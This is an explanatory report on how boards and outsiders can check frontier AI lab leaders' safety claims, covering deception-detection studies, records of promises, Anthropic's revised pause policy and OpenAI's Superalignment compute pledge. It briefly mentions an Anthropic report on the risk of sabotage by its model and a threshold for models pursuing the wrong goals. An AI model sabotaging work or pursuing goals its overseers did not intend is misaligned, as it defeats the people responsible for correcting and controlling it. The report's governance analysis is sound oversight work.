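# How boards and outside parties can verify the real priorities of frontier AI lab leaders

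## What a leader's real priorities are and why they are hard to see

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are the best-known Western examples. Several of their leaders have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, while competing to build it. A common defence is that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better for a careful company to do it. Whether a company is careful depends on a few executives, who decide when to release a model, how long to test it and whether to stop a training run. Most outsiders learn of these decisions afterwards. Boards, trustees, regulators and the public need a way to check leaders' claims that safety comes first.

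### Priorities under conflict

A leader's real priority is what the leader protects when safety conflicts with speed, money or control. Without such a conflict, quite different priorities produce the same behaviour. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. A leader who cares only about revenue would pay for that work, and so would one who is deeply worried about human extinction, so the spending is about as probable from either (its likelihood ratio is close to one). But if the testers want six more weeks with a finished model and a rival plans to launch on Tuesday, the leader has to give up either the extra testing or the earlier launch, and that choice is evidence of the leader's priorities.

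Priorities defined this way depend on what the leader would have to give up. A leader might accept a two-week delay for safety but refuse a six-month one, so "does safety come first?" has no useful answer without specifying how much safety and what would be given up for it. The leader's feelings do not settle the question either, because a person can sincerely fear the technology and still compromise on safety every time a competitor makes a move.

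A leader's priorities are harder to see when the leader believes that staying ahead is itself the safety policy, because the lab at the front can study dangerous systems first and set the norms for everyone else. To such a leader, speed and safety rarely seem to conflict. The argument may be right, but it also justifies nearly every decision that a merely ambitious leader would make. An overseer can therefore learn more from a specific conflict, such as when a particular test would delay a launch, than from the leader's general strategy.

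### Four explanations for one statement

Take a chief executive who tells a newspaper that the company will never release a model before it is safe.

A leader may mean what they say in interviews. If so, their private conduct should match their public statements. For example, they would delay a launch without issuing a press release about it, say the same things in internal messages, and personally tell the board about bad test results early.

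The statement may be strategic positioning, meant to attract recruits who want to work on safety, reassure investors who worry about scandal, or win lighter regulation. An insincere leader can make the statement as easily as a sincere one, so a signal that requires the leader to give something up separates the two better. If the statement is positioning, we should expect the leader to take care where people are watching and where care requires little sacrifice, change the message to suit the listener, and drop the safeguard once keeping it means giving up more than the reputation is worth.

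A leader may also be sincere about safety but unable to act on it, because rivals will not wait or investors will not fund a delay. The leader's conduct then falls short of their words, as it does when talk of safety is positioning, and a leader who is positioning has good reason to claim to be constrained. The two behave differently when the pressure eases. If money is plentiful or a rival stumbles, a constrained leader uses the extra room to do more on safety. Until then, they try to loosen the constraint, for example by supporting rules that bind their own company as tightly as its rivals. They also have no reason to hide the shortfall from the board.

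A leader may also have meant a promise when making it and changed since. If so, the leader's conduct should fit the promise up to a point that an overseer can roughly date, and depart from it afterward. Evidence from before that point, however impressive, then reveals little about the leader's present priorities. The change need not be shameful, since the leader may have learned that a particular danger was smaller than it had seemed. But a leader who has honestly changed their mind ought to give a reason and revise the promise.

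More than one of these explanations can apply to the same leader. A leader may be sincere about biological weapons, constrained on release dates, and positioning themselves strategically on regulation, so a conclusion about one issue doesn't necessarily apply to another.

### Who oversees the labs, and what they see

| Overseer | What it normally sees |
|---|---|
| Directors | Board papers and management presentations, a few times a year |
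| Nonprofit parent, such as the OpenAI Foundation | What its board learns from the company it controls |
| Trustees, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | What the company and its directors tell them |
| Shareholders | Financial results and public reports; large investors also get private briefings |
| Attorneys general | Filings, complaints and whatever they demand in an inquiry |
| Regulators | Reports that the law requires, and answers to formal questions |
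| Outside evaluators | A model, or some documents, for a limited time and on terms the lab accepts |
| Employees | Daily decisions in their own teams, and internal messages |
| The public | Speeches, published policies, products, leaks and court records |

The people with power over a lab's leader are seldom the ones who see the leader's conduct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint and remove a majority of its directors. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a model release. Neither group attends the meeting where a manager decides to shorten a test, and the engineers who do attend cannot dismiss anybody. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so other investors could not outvote him even if they saw everything. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors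 also have to think about its search, advertising and cloud businesses.

Directors ordinarily rely on the chief executive for information, even though they have legal rights to information that outsiders lack. They work part-time, management drafts the papers they read, and the staff who brief them depend on the chief executive for their jobs and promotions. The chief executive also usually has a large say in the agenda, and so in which incidents the board discusses and which are only mentioned in its papers.

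The chief executive selects and summarises much of what the board hears, which need not involve bad faith, since somebody has to do it. This works fairly well for a decision such as whether to lease another data centre, because the chief executive and the board want roughly the same thing and the accounts will eventually show who was right. It works less well when the board is trying to judge the chief executive's own priorities, because its main source of information is the person it is examining. Omissions are especially hard to catch, since a board that is never told about a skipped test has the same information it would have if no test had been skipped. Several reassuring briefings are also not independent evidence if they all passed through the same office.

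### What a personal impression is worth

People are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies on the spot and without aids. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether a speaker was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They leaned towards belief, so they recognised 61% of the truths and only 47% of the lies. Police officers, judges, auditors and others whose jobs supposedly train them for the task did no better than other people who judged the same statements. These results bear on a related claim that a director might make, that years of working with somebody are enough to judge their character, but they don't test it directly.

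No small group seems to be much better than average at detecting lies. In later work by the same pair, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individuals scored about 75%, no higher than the luckiest of that many people would score by guessing. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that accuracy was not significantly related to confidence, age or experience.

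A boardroom differs from these experiments, where the typical statement lasted 52 seconds and came from a stranger. Some of the differences make lies harder to detect. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo compared, earlier exposure to a speaker raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%, but across the wider literature judges were also more likely to believe speakers they had seen before. People were more likely than onlookers to believe someone they were talking with, and they had more trouble detecting lies that the speaker had prepared. A chief executive presenting to the board is familiar to the directors, talks with them and comes well prepared. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so a sincere leader who is nervous may seem dishonest.

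Higher stakes and professional interest do not appear to make people better at detecting deception. *Investment Professionals' Ability to Detect Deception* (Krueger, 2017) summarises an experiment in which finance professionals heard recordings of real executives, some from companies that had withheld information and later faced action by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The professionals judged 51.8% of the financial statements correctly. When they felt very confident, they were right only 33% of the time.

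People do catch lies outside the laboratory, but rarely by watching the liar. In research cited by Bond and DePaulo, people who were asked how they had discovered a lie said it took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or a third party.

All this research also concerns speakers who know their statements are false, so even a perfect lie detector would leave most of the overseer's problem unsolved. A leader who sincerely expects to put safety first but will give in during the first hard week is not lying. The constrained leader may not be lying either, and the leader who later changed was not lying at the time. Even positioning can consist entirely of true statements.

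### Reading executives' words by machine

Software can at least compare the language of thousands of executives, and researchers can check its predictions against what came out later. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, counted words in 29,663 transcripts of earnings calls from 2003 to 2007. On these calls, executives present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. The researchers labelled a call deceptive if the company later restated the accounts under discussion and the restatement looked serious, using four increasingly strict definitions. On the calls labelled deceptive, chief executives used more extreme positive words ("fantastic"), fewer anxious words, more appeals to common knowledge and fewer mentions of shareholder value.

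The model for chief executives ranked a random deceptive call as more suspicious than a random truthful one 57% to 63% of the time, depending on how deception was defined. The model for finance chiefs did so 58% to 67% of the time. These results are better than chance and about as good as those of models built on accounting figures, but they are a poor basis for accusing anybody. Under the strictest definition, which required an SEC enforcement release alleging fraud or a material misstatement, only 274 of 17,150 chief executives' calls were deceptive. Flagging the most suspicious tenth of calls caught about a quarter of the deceptive ones, but about 96% of the flagged calls were not deceptive by that definition. Larcker and Zakolyukina add that they could not be sure the executives knew of the misstatement, that counting words ignores context, and that the companies they studied were relatively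 large and profitable.

Later models have scored higher, but it is still unclear what they detect. In *The tangled webs we weave*, Hyde, Bachura and colleagues trained a model to estimate how likely a chief executive was to be deceiving analysts. A 2023 press release from the Strategic Management Society, *A new study uses machine learning to predict CEO deception*, put the model's accuracy at 85%. That figure means little without the share of deceptive calls in the sample. Under Larcker and Zakolyukina's strictest definition, a program that labeled every chief executive truthful would be right 98% of the time. More useful here is the finding that analysts tended to give deceptive chief executives better recommendations, and that the most prestigious analysts were the slowest to notice the deception. Hyde also warned that leaders could run their speeches through the same software and edit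 out the signs.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, used sound from company calls to predict which companies would file their accounts late. Their system scored about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a checklist of evasive answers applied to the text scored 0.55. However, filing late is not the same as lying. Most of the audio signal also remained when they shuffled the sound within each call, so the system may be detecting something about the company or the recording more than the timing of an evasive reply.

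*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) matched 109 calls that preceded restatements with 218 calls from similar companies. A model using only the text of the calls scored 0.63, while one using only public facts, such as the company's size, losses and changes of auditor, scored 0.65. Adding the text to those facts did not detectably improve the score, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful improvement. Calls from two or three years earlier scored about as high as the last call before the restatement, which suggests that the text partly reflects what kind of company it comes from.

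Applying any of this to AI labs would be even harder. When a company restates its accounts, researchers get a date and an official admission that the earlier figures were wrong. Safety claims have no equivalent, so researchers would have little data for training a model of lab leaders' language and no firm evidence to check its results against.

### Misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion

An overseer may trust a leader whose real priority differs from the stated one, which leaves the company unchecked when it needs a check. An overseer may also mistake a sincere leader for a fraud. The lab can then lose its most careful executive, a worse rival can take the lead, and other leaders can learn that they will be punished for being candid about problems.

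Catching more deception often means wrongly suspecting more honest people. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2017), Hobson, Mayew and colleagues gave 31 auditors, with an average of 24 years' experience, excerpts of chief executives answering analysts. The auditors judged 83% of the honest companies correctly and 43% of the fraudulent ones. Others, who were first told that liars often feel and show discomfort, judged 72% of the honest companies correctly and 70% of the fraudulent ones. The drop on honest companies was too small to be statistically reliable in a group this size. The gain on fraudulent ones probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had picked most of the excerpts for a wide gap in vocal signs of this discomfort.

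Their explanation for the auditors' starting point also applies well to directors. Clients pay auditors, and an auditor who raises a false alarm soon suffers for it, so over a career auditors learn to avoid false alarms more than to find fraud. A director who doubts the chief executive also suffers quickly, through a soured relationship and perhaps a lost board seat, while the harm from believing too easily comes later and falls largely on other people. Outside critics have the opposite incentive, since an unfair accusation against a lab seldom does them much harm.

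## Testing public commitments against later conduct

An overseer can check whether a promise was kept without judging the character of the person who made it. If a company said in May that it would publish a safety report with every major model, anyone can check in September whether it did. This works only if somebody recorded the promise's exact wording at the time, because companies edit their web pages and people tend to remember a promise as firmer or looser than it was.

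### Keeping a record of promises

A director, trustee or journalist can keep the record in a spreadsheet, with one row for each promise:

1. Copy the exact wording, including footnotes and definitions, and save the page. Companies often put the exceptions in the footnotes.
2. Date the promise and note who made it and in what form. A remark in an interview carries less weight than a published policy, and a published policy carries less than a formal undertaking such as OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
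3. Write down what would count as a breach before knowing how things turn out. This is easy for "a report within 30 days of release". It is harder for OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute to safety research, because the record-keeper first has to settle which compute the 20% refers to.
4. Name who could observe a breach. Anybody can see that a report is missing, but only staff can see who has access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. If nobody outside management could notice a breach, a clean record means little.
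5. Check at the deadline, or when the promise's condition comes true, and keep the evidence.
6. If the company changes the promise, record whether it announced the change before or after the promise began to bind, and by how long.

A promise begins to bind a company when keeping it would mean doing something the company would rather not do. If the company revises the promise a year before that point, its board and critics have time to object. If it revises the promise that same week, it looks much more like it is trying to avoid keeping it. If it revises the promise afterwards, it has broken it, even if the new document permits what the company did.

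The record should also separate promises from plans. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' commitments, asks labs to do the same. It also suggests that a lab promise to adopt a measure if all the other labs do, when the measure would be burdensome and ineffective for one lab alone, and explain what assurance it would accept. Such a promise is easy to record if its condition goes in the same row.

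### The White House and Seoul commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three others signed in July, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. A company received a point wherever its own public disclosures up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

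The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took the top six places with at least 60% each. These six companies make up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence, and for seven of the eight commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. A lab may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. Some of the signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. But some points were easy to get. One question was whether the company advances AI safety research, which any frontier lab would probably pass.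 Wang and colleagues also note that the public record does not make clear whether signing changed how companies acted. OpenAI's first place is therefore weak evidence that its leaders care more about safety than Anthropic's or Google's do.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made further promises. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. The first promise is easy to check. In early 2026 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. The second promise is much harder to check because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

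### Whether the board approved the promise

Sometimes an overseer can test a promise on the day a leader makes it, by checking whether the leader consulted the board first. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to run their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita reasoned that, because chief executives take major decisions to their boards, signatories who meant to change how they ran their companies would have asked their boards first.

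For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked companies whether their boards had approved the chief executive's decision to sign the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the board had not. SFOF (2024), a group of US state finance officials, later cited this count in a letter attacking the statement. In *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), an article on Shareholder Forum's site, Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives had not seen signing as a major step. They acknowledged that this could be innocent, since some may have believed their companies already met the standard.

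Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, then looked for the paperwork that a real change would have required. According to Fortune (2021), they reviewed the governance guidelines, bylaws, shareholder documents and director pay policies of 136 US public companies whose chief executives had signed. They found little sign of change. The survey is weaker evidence than the documents because only about a quarter of the signatories' companies answered it, but both support the same conclusion.

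A director of an AI lab can run the same test in an afternoon by checking whether the board discussed the safety promise before the chief executive announced it, and whether anybody then changed a budget, a launch schedule or a bonus plan. The second part matters more, because a chief executive with a compliant board can easily pass the first. Anthropic passes the first part because its safety framework has required the board to approve changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same rule applied when the company removed the framework's best-known promise.

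### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other lab had such a framework. The policy required specific safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model could significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including security against theft by criminals. Still more capable models would need ASL-4, with security against theft by states.

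The table gives each version's wording on pausing. For the first version, it uses PC Gamer's quotation and Williams and Freund's description of the exception. The other wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (2026).

| In force from | What Anthropic wrote about pausing | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models when safeguards fall behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
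| May 2025 | For a model in training that needs ASL-3 security: "we will pause training until we have implemented" it | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it clearly leads with a highly capable model, or if all rivals with such models have strong safeguards | All other situations |
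| July 2026 | As in February, and elsewhere Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | All other situations, where a pause is optional |

Footnote 17 of the May 2025 version contains the exception, which dates from October 2024. Most readers would have stopped at the summary on the opening page, where Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it was to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

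In February 2026 the company turned the stronger safeguards for future models into recommendations for the whole industry and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. It also promised a public list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

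Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The company could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and RAND, a research organisation, had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

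Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it at length. His most interesting argument, which Williams and Freund also relay, is that the old policy gave everybody involved a reason not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, though he did not think it had led to unreasonable calls. He also argued that ASL-3 had made people work harder because it was demanding but reachable, and that the goals beyond it were too far out of reach to have the same effect. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

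Critics objected to the impression Anthropic had left. Williams and Freund write that people had treated the pause as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. They think the change makes the company more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and they worry that other labs will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything extra in return. They also point out that competition does not explain everything Anthropic left out, since it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability, without helping rivals much. Even so, their view grew more favourable as they studied the new policy, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the company as basically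 giving up on hard commitments, but thought breaking them openly now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

Anthropic says it changed its policy before the promise began to bind, and for the promise to pause this seems right. ASL-3 had been in place since May 2025, and the company had not announced any model that needed ASL-4. But a related promise was close to binding. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old rules, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as above it. For this threshold, the company would then have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from a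 model pursuing the wrong goals to acceptable levels. The new policy dropped that obligation. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, also on 10 February, so it had not stopped doing this kind of work.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic justified the change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger lay elsewhere. That may well be correct, but a board would want to know whether anyone had made the argument before activation was near.

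Of the four explanations for a leader's safety statements, Anthropic offers constraint, and some of its later conduct looks like an attempt to loosen that constraint or to do what it could within it. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and for blocking the training of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, although no published promise appears to have required one. However, Williams and Freund had judged in the spring that Anthropic was doing less to push for regulation than its own argument required. In July the company also reduced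 the number of staff who must receive unredacted risk reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of the material and its own growth.

The announcement is consistent with an honest change of mind, since it is dated, gives reasons and sets out a revised promise. Karnofsky's account is less consistent with one, because he said he had never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea. But he joined the company full-time only in 2025, so his view is weak evidence of what Amodei intended in 2023. Board minutes and early drafts of the policy might be better evidence.

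A leader who made the promise for positioning would be expected to drop a safeguard when it became expensive, and the timing of the revision is consistent with that. Anthropic made the revision openly, but this is only slight evidence against positioning, because the company had promised to publish any change before it took effect and outsiders would have noticed a missing pause clause within hours. A positioning leader is therefore about as likely to have made the revision as a constrained one. A sincere leader might have written the same footnote in 2024, but would have had little reason to let readers think the promise was unconditional.

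Labs other than Anthropic also have such exceptions. OpenAI reserved the right in its April 2025 framework to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

### Late and missing safety reports

A simpler way to use the record is to compare a model's release date with the publication date of its safety documents. The White House commitments included one to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's tests and limits, on 16 April. Google told critics that the March release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. The commitment did not specify whether an experimental release counted, so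 a record that describes the model card as three weeks late should also include Google's reply.

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months. It released the revision on 20 August, more than three months after that deadline. On the same day, it published a model card for Grok 4, which it had released without one on 9 July.

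Meta met its deadlines, publishing a framework a week before the Paris summit and releasing its Llama 4 models with a model card in April 2025. The card described tests of whether the models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but gave no results. Judged only on dates, Meta would rank above the other two, even though readers could learn little about the danger from its card.

A late document reveals little about a leader until somebody finds out why it was late. The staff may have finished the tests and fallen behind on the writing, which is a minor failing. Or the company may have launched the model before the tests were finished, in which case somebody chose the launch date over the safety work. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, but a director can find out by asking for the dates on the internal test results and the name of the person who approved the launch.

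### How a record of promises can mislead

A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. A lab that had promised to test its models "regularly" could have waited a year without breaking its promise.

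Labs that promise little also look good under this kind of test. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so it has no score in the study by Wang and colleagues, which looks better than a low one. If critics punish every broken promise but ignore labs that make none, a lab's lawyers have good reason to write fewer and vaguer promises. An overseer can reduce this problem by scoring how much a lab has promised separately from how much it has kept, asking labs that have promised little to state in writing when they would delay a model, and recording any refusal to answer.

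Goals that a lab sets and grades for itself need similar care. The goals Anthropic published in February 2026 included launching ambitious research projects on security. Five weeks later it reported that it had done so, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The original goal required only a launch, so meeting it did not show whether the research would work.

A leader with a perfect record may have made only promises that were easy to keep. Publishing a model card, for example, takes some staff time and rarely delays a sale, so a leader who would cut a test short to beat a rival could still publish every card on schedule.

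## Measuring what safety work receives in compute, staff and money

How a lab divides its chips is better evidence of its leader's real priority than an interview, and a board can ask for the figures. Giving a fifth of the chips to safety work is a much bigger sacrifice than writing a model card, which takes a few days of somebody's time, because a chip running a safety experiment can't also train the next model or serve a paying customer. Whoever allocates the chips has to choose between safety, speed and revenue every few months, usually in private.

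Compute is harder to fake than most things a lab could report. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips appear on invoices, draw electricity and leave usage logs, whereas a lab can inflate its safety headcount by changing job titles.

Refused requests for chips usually reveal more about leaders' priorities than the total resources safety work receives, because each refusal shows that an executive chose another use for the chips over a safety experiment. OpenAI's Superalignment team made many requests for chips.

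### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safe.

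Descriptions of the pledge soon began to omit the words "secured to date". Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He later described the pledge as an effective way to keep staff, a benefit a company can get from a safety statement whether or not the statement is sincere.

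Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. For the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. All said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets. According to these sources, senior staff routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

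Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The first account would mean that the team's access to compute depended more on Sutskever's standing in the company than on OpenAI's pledge, while the second would mean that OpenAI was neglecting the pledge even while Sutskever still had influence.

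Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later estimated that it actually received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Murati reportedly told Leike to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

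Most of these people spoke anonymously, and a team that wants more compute may overstate how much it should get. Probably every research team at a frontier lab feels short of compute. To tell whether this team was a low priority or just faced the same shortage as everyone else, an overseer would need to know how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests, which a director could have found out by asking.

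Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded them into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model may hear about problems sooner, but the change also makes their work harder to measure, because the team no longer has its own budget. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's public criticism by promising to keep "elevating our safety work", with a greater emphasis on testing models under development.

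In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute "we had secured" to AI safety over several years, and was keeping to this. It said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team, but gave no figure for what that work had received. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) left out the limit to compute already secured and described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Altman also left out the limit in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024).

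OpenAI's later account is partly right. OpenAI said in 2023 that many teams would contribute, so it never promised all the compute to the Superalignment team. But it did promise the compute for "superintelligence alignment", which it treated as separate from the safety of current products. By 2024 the pledge covered AI safety in general, so OpenAI could count compute used for a filter that stops ChatGPT from producing hate speech.

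OpenAI can also argue that it hasn't broken the pledge yet, because the four years run until July 2027. Its original plan could also explain the wait, since the team was supposed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person before using "vast amounts of compute" to scale the work up. But if OpenAI was following that schedule, it could have told the team roughly when its chips would arrive. One of Kahn's sources said the team never even learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%.

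### What 20% could have meant

According to the same source, the promise might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Because a lab's compute grows so fast, these readings differ much more than they seem to.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its fleet every year. It has 300 units in the second year, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, for a four-year total of 4,000 unit-years (one unit running for one year). Tripling is plausible because OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

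| What the lab gives safety | Unit-years over four years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's fleet | 20 + 60 + 180 + 540 = 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original fleet, kept for four years | 20 × 4 = 80 | 2% |
| A twentieth of the original fleet each year | 5 × 4 = 20 | 0.5% |

The first reading gives safety forty times as much as the last, and a spokesperson could describe either as 20%. The word "secured" might also include chips that the lab had ordered but not yet installed. If the lab had already ordered its entire second-year fleet, giving safety a fifth of that fleet from the second year on would bring the total to 200 unit-years, or 5%.

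Delaying the compute given to safety also lightens the burden on a lab whose fleet is growing. The lab could give safety one unit a year for three years and 77 units in the fourth, and still reach the 80 unit-years in the second row of the table. Those 77 units would be less than 3% of its fourth-year fleet, whereas 20 units in the first year would have been a fifth of its fleet at the time.

The 2% in the table is an average over four years, so it is not directly comparable with the reported share of 1% to 2% for a team that lasted only ten months. In the first year, a fifth of the original fleet is 20% of the lab's compute and a twentieth is 5%. The reported share is below both, although rapid growth during the year would narrow the gap with the 5%. OpenAI's best defence is therefore that it meant to provide most of the compute later. It could have prevented this dispute by stating a minimum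 for each year and whether the 20% would grow with the fleet.

### What is public about each lab's safety resources

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its research compute. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%. The 6% is a share of research compute only, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which is a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured.

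Even 6% is a large amount of money. By one estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, a period that includes that week, came to almost $10 billion. If all of that had gone to research and the week was typical, safety research would have used about $600 million. The true figure must be lower, since Anthropic also uses its chips to serve customers. One week may well not be typical, because a large training run could shrink safety's share for a month without anyone cutting the safety budget.

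The figure will be more useful once there is a second one to compare it with. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on a slower pace. It also plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor those numbers. Amodei has argued for using the time gained from a slowdown for safety research. If competition is keeping the share near 6%, the share should rise when competition eases, and the training delay Anthropic announced in November is an early chance to check.

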